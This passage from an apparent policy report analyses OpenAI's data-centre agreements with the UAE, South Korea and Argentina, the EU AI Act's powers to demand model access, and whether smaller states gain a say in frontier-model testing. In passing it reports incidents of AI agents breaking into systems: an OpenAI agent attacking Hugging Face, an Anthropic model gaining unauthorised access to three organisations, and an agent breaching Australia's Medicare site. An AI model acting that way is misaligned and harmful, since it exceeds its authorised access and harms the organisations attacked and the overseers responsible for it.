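The security document also lists "maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" among the programme's guiding principles, so a partner should not expect its own site to match the best American ones.

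OpenAI's offer doesn't mention letting partner governments test models. The closest it comes is a wish to collaborate on "global democratic input to shape AI", which an opinion survey might satisfy.

None of the three agreements appears to be public, so the table relies on announcements and press reports.

| | UAE | South Korea | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced size | 1 gigawatt, within a planned 5 | None | 500 megawatts |
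| Announced cost | $30 billion | None | $25 billion |
| Who pays | The Emirati company G42 builds; its partners' shares are not public | Not settled | Sur Energy leads; OpenAI pays nothing upfront |
| Who owns the site | Apparently G42 | No site announced | Apparently Sur Energy or a joint venture |
| Who may use the capacity | OpenAI and its customers in the region; no published Emirati share | Not settled | OpenAI as main buyer |
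| US approval for chips | No licence for named recipients since July 2026 | Apparently none at present | Apparently none at present |
| Built by early December 2026 | Two buildings, not yet in service | Nothing announced | Nothing reported |

### The United Arab Emirates: a campus for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published later in May 2025, describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

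G42, which owns the site, is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 (2025) describes the cluster as "being built by G42 for OpenAI", which makes OpenAI the customer and leaves G42 with much of the construction risk. How the partners share the $30 billion is unknown. Oracle is probably buying some of the chips, since it was among the first companies to get export licences for them.

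It is also unclear how much of the capacity Emiratis will get, because the partners have not announced a reserved share for the UAE. OpenAI says the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says it could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. The cluster could do both when demand is low, but if demand exceeds capacity, someone will have to decide which users get priority.

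In early December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers check the systems before a site goes into service, so OpenAI's 2026 target was close but not yet met. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that the developer is about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

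The buildings were finished even though the region had been at war for much of the year. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Four of Reuters' anonymous sources said the UAE will now probably spread the later phases of the 5-gigawatt project over several sites. Officials are also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

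The war has also weakened the commercial case for data centres in the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that before the war it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre there, slightly less than in the United States. It assumes a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computers) and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than an American one.

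### What the UAE gave for its chips

The UAE needed American permission to equip the data centres with chips, and the US government used this to make the UAE act on its investment pledges. In October 2025 it licensed the sale of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to American customers in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States.

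G42 got its own approval the next month, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security estimates that these chips would use about 100 megawatts, half the capacity of the two new buildings. It also says that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year.

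Judged by the five questions, the UAE's promise to invest in America is one of the firmest commitments in any of these partnerships, because the US government could withhold the chips until the money arrived. Nobody had comparable power to make OpenAI keep its commitments.

On 10 July 2026 the US dropped most of the licensing through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its company Core42, and eight American firms (including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft) receive advanced chips without a licence. Other companies must apply to the US government to join the list. The approval for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned corporations, so the national oil company would have to apply to import its own chips.

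According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. If that means dollar for dollar, the first gigawatt alone would require the UAE to invest another $30 billion in the United States. The UAE had also agreed in the original deal to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters. Even so, Just Security finds it unclear what the US gained from the July rule, which came with no visible new concession on China and removed the security conditions on earlier shipments.

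The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. The bureau expects both to have become American companies by then; otherwise, they will need to apply to keep their status. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42. If so, the UAE would have secured its chips partly by giving up majority ownership of the company building its flagship data centre.

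### Abu Dhabi's four agreements of November 2026

The agreements that Abu Dhabi announced with OpenAI in early November 2026 are mostly about using AI. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes them:

- The emirate's government and OpenAI are converting selected regulations into a form that AI systems can read, to help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The only pilot so far concerns food imports.
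- The national oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models on computers in the UAE.
- Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use AI to analyse investments and their risks.
- Inception42, a G42 company, will work with OpenAI for five years to spread AI through government, business and education.

The food-import pilot is the most carefully designed. Officials keep the final decision, and the system links each assessment to the regulation behind it, so a trader refused a permit could in principle see why. Only the ADNOC agreement is reported to specify where the computing happens. That agreement should benefit the UAE directly through local data centres, since an oil company has good reasons to keep its geological data in the country. The report does not say whether ADNOC will use Stargate UAE, and it mentions no testing of OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities.

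### South Korea: an agreement to evaluate opportunities

The memorandum between South Korea's science ministry and OpenAI is much weaker. OpenAI (2025) says its purpose is "to evaluate opportunities for building AI data centers outside the Seoul Metropolitan Area", so the parties could fulfil it by concluding that there were no good opportunities. OpenAI's separate agreements with SK Telecom and three Samsung companies are no firmer, since the parties undertake only to "explore" and "assess". OpenAI announced no site, capacity, budget or date for any of these projects.

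Samsung Electronics and SK hynix plan to raise production of memory chips, which OpenAI needs, with a target of 900,000 silicon wafers a month, the only large number in the announcement. The chips give South Korea something to bargain with, but they belong to two companies that make money by selling them and have little reason to delay a large order so that a government institute can test a model.

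Eleven months later there was still nothing to announce. Kim Kyoung-hoon, who heads OpenAI's Korean business, said the project was taking longer than expected and that OpenAI now needed a somewhat different data centre from the one it had imagined in October 2025. 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*, also reports that OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure firms about processing users' requests inside the country. That would require much less than a new campus.

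Meanwhile, Korean companies have gone ahead with other projects. Lee (2026) reports in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* that SK Telecom is building a data centre in Ulsan with Amazon's cloud division and plans to open it in the second half of 2027. SK's chairman said that talks with global technology companies about the expansion were moving quickly, so OpenAI could still become a customer there. Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea* describes a GS Group project, the country's first gigawatt-scale AI data centre to enter construction. South Korea doesn't need OpenAI's help to build data centres, which should strengthen its bargaining position.

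The country also seems to need no American licence for the chips at present. US rules require one for the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but according to the July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces this only for the UAE, certain groups of countries, and companies based in some of them. Neither South Korea nor Argentina is in those groups. The bureau announced this enforcement policy in guidance and could presumably reverse it the same way.

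### Argentina: a buyer that has not yet bought

In Argentina, the energy company Sur Energy would build the data centre and OpenAI would be a customer. New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia* reports that Sur Energy leads the project and that OpenAI would put in no money upfront, becoming the main buyer of computing capacity only after construction. President Javier Milei's government announced the plan, which has a projected investment of $25 billion and would fall under RIGI, Argentina's incentive scheme for large investments.

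This arrangement leaves OpenAI with very little risk. Sur Energy has to raise the money, and lenders will want to know who is going to pay for the capacity. A signed contract to buy it for, say, fifteen years would satisfy them. A letter of intent normally wouldn't, because the buyer can usually still withdraw. Argentina offers tax and customs advantages through the incentive scheme, so it too may give something up before OpenAI has to spend anything.

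The headline figure also calls for some caution. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia*, gives the size as 500 megawatts, which works out at $50 million per megawatt, compared with $30 million for the first phase in the UAE. The two estimates may cover different things, such as power plants or later generations of chips, but nobody has published a breakdown that would explain the gap.

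By September 2026 the project had not got far. Cabada, in *Patagonia se convierte en polo de data centers de IA*, lists OpenAI among the companies still evaluating investments in the region, and InfoMoney's *Frio e terras baratas* (2026), a Reuters story in Portuguese, describes Argentina's data-centre projects as at an early stage. Patagonia's cold air, wind and plentiful land give companies some reason to build there, but so far Argentina has gained only an announcement, and OpenAI can still choose whether to invest.

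### Does hosting give a state control?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Malaysia in May 2025 that "infrastructure is destiny," according to *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025). He also described how OpenAI and its partners would share the work: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering."

The host country controls the physical site, so it can inspect the building, refuse a permit, cut off the electricity and apply its own law to everyone who works there. But these are mostly powers to stop things, and a government that switched off the site would cut off its own ministries and companies along with OpenAI. Local processing also helps to keep sensitive data in the country, though American law can sometimes apply to data that an American company holds abroad.

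Who paid for the site also affects each side's bargaining position. When a foreign company pays to build a mine, the host government's position usually improves once the mine is finished, because the company can't move it. In Argentina, OpenAI would have no construction money at stake. In the UAE, G42 has built the halls, so at least part of the capital at risk is Emirati. If OpenAI left, G42 would need another tenant for a very large, specialised complex.

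OpenAI keeps control of a model's weights wherever the computers are. The security document says of access to OpenAI's models and systems: "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." It makes no exception for the host government or the owner of the building. The document also promises hardware-backed security and strong cryptography, which should make it hard for even someone who seized the machines to copy a usable model.

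OpenAI also decides which models a site gets. Under the security document, some advanced models may carry risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", so a host could pay for a data centre and never receive the newest model. This is a reasonable precaution, especially for a site within range of Iranian missiles, but it could leave the host with an old model, which loses much of its value within a year or two.

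The US government controls the supply of chips. If G42's approval lapsed in April 2027, computers already in Abu Dhabi would keep running, but G42 would need a new approval to expand or to replace worn-out parts. Washington can also restrict access to models directly. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and a data centre with approved chips in the UAE would not have restored their access.

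Hosts can choose what to use a model for, as Abu Dhabi has done with its food-import pilot, and ask OpenAI to adapt it to their language. But they could do much of this with a model running in Texas, so "steering" is too strong a word for what they have. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, who shared the stage with Kwon, described the arrangement more modestly: "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

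Evtimov also suggested using open-source models for some purposes, such as government services. This would give a state much more control, since no supplier could withdraw the model. The July rule makes this easier for the UAE, whose government agencies can now import chips in their own name. The UAE could gain this control by owning chips and running open models, without hosting OpenAI.

Hosting data centres may have gained the UAE more influence over the US government than over AI companies. Just Security argues that the July rule will increase the country's influence over American AI policy, and the new export status covers satellites and military equipment as well as chips. Few states could repeat this, because the UAE also offered enormous investments and supported the US in a war. The article notes that Sheikh Tahnoun had also bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture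 founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, and suggests that these ties may have helped.

### Testing rights

No public account of the three agreements mentions a right for the host country to test OpenAI's models, before or after release. South Korea's arrangements for evaluating models are in separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic and do not depend on a data centre. Argentina is in a weak position to demand testing rights because OpenAI, the prospective customer, has not committed to buy anything.

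The UAE was in the best position to ask. It was OpenAI's first partner under the programme, it had money and cheap energy, and in May 2025 the company badly wanted a foreign site to show other governments. It is unknown whether Emirati negotiators raised the subject. They visibly pursued chips, and they got them. Australia's expectations for data-centre developers also focus on other matters, such as energy and jobs.

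Such a right would fit naturally in the security document, which promises that each deployment of a new model "will undergo risk evaluation prior to deployment" without specifying who will do it. Since the evaluation follows OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, OpenAI presumably does it alone. A host could ask for ten days to test each new model before it runs on local machines, and for permission to publish the results. The host could enforce this better than most testing promises because it controls the electricity. OpenAI could still release the model everywhere else, so the host would gain a say only over deployment at its own site.

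## The European Union: access to models by law

The EU's AI Act lets a single regulator demand access to companies' models, so the 27 member states don't have to ask each company for it the way Singapore and Australia do. That regulator, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) and has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It has demanded information from companies, but there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency did get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in September, after five months of negotiation.

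### What the Commission can demand

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but Soares (2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026.

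| Subject | What the law provides | Duty began | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Companies keep technical documentation and supply it on request | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Serious incidents | Companies report them if the model has systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Access to a model | Companies provide it when the Commission requests it for an evaluation | On request | 2 August 2026 |
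| Corrections | The Commission can require changes, or withdrawal from the EU market | On request | 2 August 2026 |

Special rules apply to models that were on the market before August 2025, but the frontier models of 2026 are all newer than that.

Under *Article 91* of the amended AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation a company is already required to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. Unlike in a technical exchange, the Commission chooses the questions, sets the deadline, and can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

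The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model to establish compliance if the documents were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The provision does well on all five questions for reading a clause. The company "shall" provide the access, the request specifies what it must provide and by when, and refusal can lead to a fine.

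*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission request a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The company must remove any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation, presumably including refusals and filters. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try. No published memorandum with a smaller state contains anything comparable.

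*Article 55* requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, so it leaves some of the same room for argument as Anthropic's assurance to Singapore about sharing incidents. But in the EU the Commission decides whether a delay was undue, subject to review by the courts. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less reluctant to send one.

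The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3% limit for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives 1%.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds on first examination that the company has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage.

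The amendment of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, left all of this in place. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, confirms that it did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it also extended the AI Office's exclusive responsibility for supervision, with some exceptions, to products that a company builds on a model from elsewhere in its own corporate group.

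### The code of practice

The Act states companies' duties broadly. For example, they must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how to comply. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed.

Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can point to the code to demonstrate compliance, while Meta has to do so another way. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and has told other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

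The Commission can still find that a signatory to the code has broken the law, because the July amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and says they create no presumption of conformity. Companies sign both the code and memoranda voluntarily, but Anthropic would still have to report serious incidents to the AI Office if it withdrew from the code, whereas withdrawing from its memorandum with Australia would leave it owing the Australian government nothing under that text.

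### Five months of talks about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos to a small group of mainly American companies, and the Commission asked for access too. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying the Commission had tried for weeks without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the AI Office its own cybersecurity model.

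In May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to discuss the risks, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. Regnier responded that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Until then, the Commission could only request access.

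Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May. One person familiar with the talks said any decision would probably need the US government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's access programme for Mythos.

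The talks then turned to security. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source as saying that the two sides still needed a framework "guaranteeing secure access to the model". Anthropic was setting a similar condition for others. It extended Mythos to 150 more companies that week, but each first had to meet its security requirements, as ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports. The condition was reasonable because criminals would want to steal the model, and it meant that the European side had to do some of the remaining work.

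The Commission responded to the American export order of 12 June by saying that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Two weeks later the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only to certain American organisations. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US government had lifted its restrictions on foreign users by mid-July.

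ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to verified organisations on 1 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

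It is hard to tell how much the law helped. The Commission had no power to compel companies before August, so the earlier failures are not evidence against the law. Access came 39 days after the power took effect, and the prospect of a formal request may have led Anthropic to grant it sooner. But by then Washington had also lifted its ban, and the two sides had had three months to agree on security. BDM presents the access as an application of Article 55, but that article sets out the companies' duties. The power to demand a model is in Article 92, and the Commission has not said that it used that power. The model also went to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, and nobody has announced that the AI Office will use the agency's tests to judge whether Anthropic complies with the Act.

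### The first formal requests

The AI Office began by asking for documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

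In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, both in the summer. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. A government that relies on a memorandum can complain about a poor answer, as Australia did when OpenAI replied late, whereas the AI Office can require the company to answer a follow-up question.

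The reporting duty also seems to have had some effect. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. California's rules had missed the attack. But the EU notice did not reach everyone who wanted it. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

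*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can plausibly argue that it does not, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. The Commission also has a plausible case for coverage. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an exemption for models that a company uses purely internally does not extend to those with systemic risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare site was also running internally, so a narrow reading of the Act could exclude the kind of incident that governments most want to hear about.

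### What testing needs besides a law

The AI Office has few testers for the powers it holds. In late July the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, compared with about 200 staff at the British institute. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office had too few resources for its tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission is adding 38 people to the office, though they may not all be evaluators. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

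The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to examine any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but it shrinks an already small pool of candidates, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that make them.

Testers also need a secure place to work. If the Commission demanded a model's weights, it would have to protect them from foreign intelligence services. The talks about Mythos suggest that even a more limited form of access took months to arrange. The Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access", which might shorten the next negotiation.

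The law also depends on companies wanting to sell their models in Europe. Giving up the whole EU market would be very expensive, but holding back one specialised model that only a few customers may use anyway would cost little. If the US government banned exports of a model again, its developer might have to choose between breaking the ban and risking a European fine, and it would almost certainly risk the fine.

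So far, Britain's voluntary arrangements have produced earlier access than the EU's law. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, whereas the AI Office's power is mainly useful once a model is on the market. But AISI has been building its relationships with the companies since 2023, while the AI Office has had its powers for four months. The EU's access should be less vulnerable to a chief executive changing their mind.

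### What a small member state gains

If Malta alone threatened to fine OpenAI 3% of its worldwide turnover, the company could leave such a small market. The Commission can make the same threat credibly because the EU has about 450 million people. The Act therefore gives Malta and Greece protections that neither could have negotiated alone. These protections apply to the models behind ChatGPT even if the countries' own agreements with OpenAI omit them.

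They also don't have to build a testing institute, because the Commission pays for the evaluators. National authorities may receive incident reports where appropriate. A Maltese firm that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

In exchange, member states gave up the power to act alone under the Act. The Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, so Malta cannot use the Act to order OpenAI to hand over a model for testing or fine it for refusing. Malta is represented on the AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before an evaluation, but it has no veto. National authorities can ask the office to act against a product the office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that developed its underlying model. The office then has up to four months to say that it will act or explain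 why it won't. In 2026, Anthropic released both Mythos 5 and its successor within a period of that length.

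## Whether the agreements give smaller states a say in testing

Among the smaller states with agreements, only the United Kingdom has a public record of testing frontier models before release. It had this access before it signed its memoranda, and a White House request interrupted the access in September 2026. Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea may influence how companies test, but there is no public sign that any of them has affected a launch. The states whose agreements are mainly about chatbots or data centres have no visible say in testing.

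### Five tests

The table compares how much say each state has in testing. It also covers whether states are told promptly about incidents, because a state that learns late about a model's misbehaviour cannot ask for the relevant tests. "Written" means that a signed text contains the right, "claimed" that a company or government has announced it, "shown" that it has happened in practice, and "absent" that there is no public sign of it.

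| State | Access before release | Say in what is tested | Right to publish | Prompt notice of incidents | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Shown | Shown | Shown | Absent | Shown for safeguards, absent for delays |
| Australia | Absent | Claimed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Singapore | Absent | Claimed | Absent | Claimed | Absent |
| Japan | Claimed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
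| South Korea | Absent | Claimed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Greece, Rwanda, Malta, Chile | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UAE, Argentina | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Only the British and Australian governments have published their texts, so "absent" is less certain for everyone else.

No entry qualifies as "written". The closest is Google DeepMind's promise to give AISI "priority technical access", which doesn't specify that the access comes before release. Britain's good results all come from practice. AISI designs its own tests, publishes findings that embarrass companies, and has found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. But no company has publicly delayed a launch because of AISI's work.

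Some of the "claimed" entries rest on weak evidence. Japan's is based on one sentence in Anthropic's Australian announcement, and a report from Japan's own institute suggests otherwise. Singapore's entry on incidents is based on a loosely worded assurance from an Anthropic official. Singapore's say in testing comes partly from its memorandum with Microsoft. Lee reports that under this memorandum the two sides will jointly develop ways to assess models. That gives Singapore some influence over methods, but not over which models Microsoft submits or when.

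The table leaves out the European Union because its rights come from the AI Act. Its powers over access and incident reports would count as "written", though they mainly apply after release.

### The legitimacy reading

Critics' objections to individual agreements add up to a general argument:

1. The signed texts commit companies to little on testing.
2. Announcements promise more, so the public overestimates how much control governments have.
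3. Companies gain public trust, customers and a voice in policy.
4. Smaller states therefore mainly lend the companies their good name.

The published texts commit companies to very little, as critics such as Chi Onwurah in Britain and Toby Walsh in Australia pointed out when their governments signed.

The announcements don't consistently support the argument that companies only want to borrow governments' credibility. A British minister oversold the OpenAI memorandum, and Anthropic oversold its Australian one. But OpenAI described its British terms accurately, and Anthropic acknowledged to reporters that Singapore lacked early access, which a company with only that aim would have kept quiet about.

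New customers are the easiest gain for the companies to demonstrate. For example, OpenAI will meet Chile's science ministry monthly and learn what it needs before any tender. It is plausible that companies also gain influence over policy, but this is harder to trace. Nobody seems to have measured whether a memorandum increases public trust in a company, though Anthropic evidently cares about public acceptance, since its agreement with Australia mentions "social licence".

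Defenders of the agreements can reply that a government can withdraw its endorsement. Australia announced an AI safety regulator seven months after signing with Anthropic, and by then its prime minister had publicly rebuked OpenAI. The British and Australian agreements also rule out any preference in procurement, so on paper the state gives up little. The critics' best answer is that a minister who has appeared beside a chief executive and still hopes for a data centre will be slow to withdraw support. Australia, for example, acted only after an AI agent had broken into a government website.

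### The leverage reading

The officials who sign these agreements make a more hopeful case:

1. An agreement opens a channel between company and government before any law exists.
2. Companies need outside testers.
3. A smaller state can trade on its expertise, market, capital or energy.
4. Even a vague text can therefore lead to a real say in testing.

Kiren Kumar, deputy chief executive of Singapore's IMDA, said the Microsoft memorandum showed how "government and industry can partner together to drive and scale good governance".

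The best example of a useful channel is the close cooperation between Anthropic and AISI after the testing incident of July 2026, though the two organisations had worked together for years and might have cooperated without a memorandum. A channel can also go unused. OpenAI signed an agreement with South Australia a month before it reported the Medicare breach, but it still sent the report to a public inbox.

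Companies do need outside testers. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, governments wanted independent checks of its claims about the model. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's analysis, explains that AISI could compare the model directly with earlier ones because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries, told The Parliament Magazine that companies like his "shouldn’t be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

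However, the outside tester doesn't have to be a government. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it could keep that pledge without a government institute. A state can argue that its institute doesn't need the company's fees and may have classified information that private evaluators lack.

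Of the four things a state might trade, only expertise has clearly helped to secure access to models before release, and only for Britain. The EU's market gives it power over companies, but it had to pass a law to use that power. Singapore's sovereign fund invested heavily in Anthropic, and an Emirati company built a data centre for OpenAI. Neither government is known to have asked for testing rights in return, so nobody knows whether capital or energy could secure them. Sceptics would expect governments to keep using this kind of leverage to get jobs, chips and investment, which voters notice more than a testing right.

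Britain has leverage over testing, but that leverage did not come from the agreements. AISI was testing models before the memoranda, so its record is stronger support for building an institute than for signing an agreement.

### Which governments got Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview allows a rough comparison between governments, because many wanted the same model within about two months. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it to roughly 50 partners, mainly American companies, which used it to find security flaws in their own software.

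AISI received Claude Mythos Preview early, for a different purpose. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected one. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published by The Decoder, reports that European authorities had almost no insight into the model at the time.

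Most other governments had to wait until June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the roughly 150 organisations, in over 15 countries, that the company then added to its access programme, subject to its security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause enormous harm if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

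| Government | When | Purpose | Memorandum with Anthropic at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April | Testing, with published results | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Japan | Announced on 3 June | Cyber defence | Yes, with the safety institute |
| South Korea | Reported on 3 June | Cyber defence | No; signed about two weeks later |
| Australia | June | Cyber defence | Yes, since 1 April |
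| EU cybersecurity agency | Invited by 1 June; no working access by 1 July | Cyber defence | None known |

ACS's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* relays a longer Financial Times list that includes France, Germany, India, Sweden and NATO. Some of the organisations in those countries may be companies rather than government bodies.

Having a memorandum doesn't seem to have determined who got access. South Korea got access before it signed one, and Anthropic invited the EU's agency without one. Japan and Australia did have memoranda, but these covered evaluation methods and technical exchange, not the defensive use of a restricted model. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* records that the company gave Britain's AISI an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release. Britain did not yet have its memorandum then. The agreements may have helped by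 giving officials someone to call, which would not appear in the public record.

The US government's attitude probably mattered more. Anthropic said the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with groups including the US government. It did not say that Washington approved each recipient, but the Korean press had reported in May that the White House opposed any expansion.

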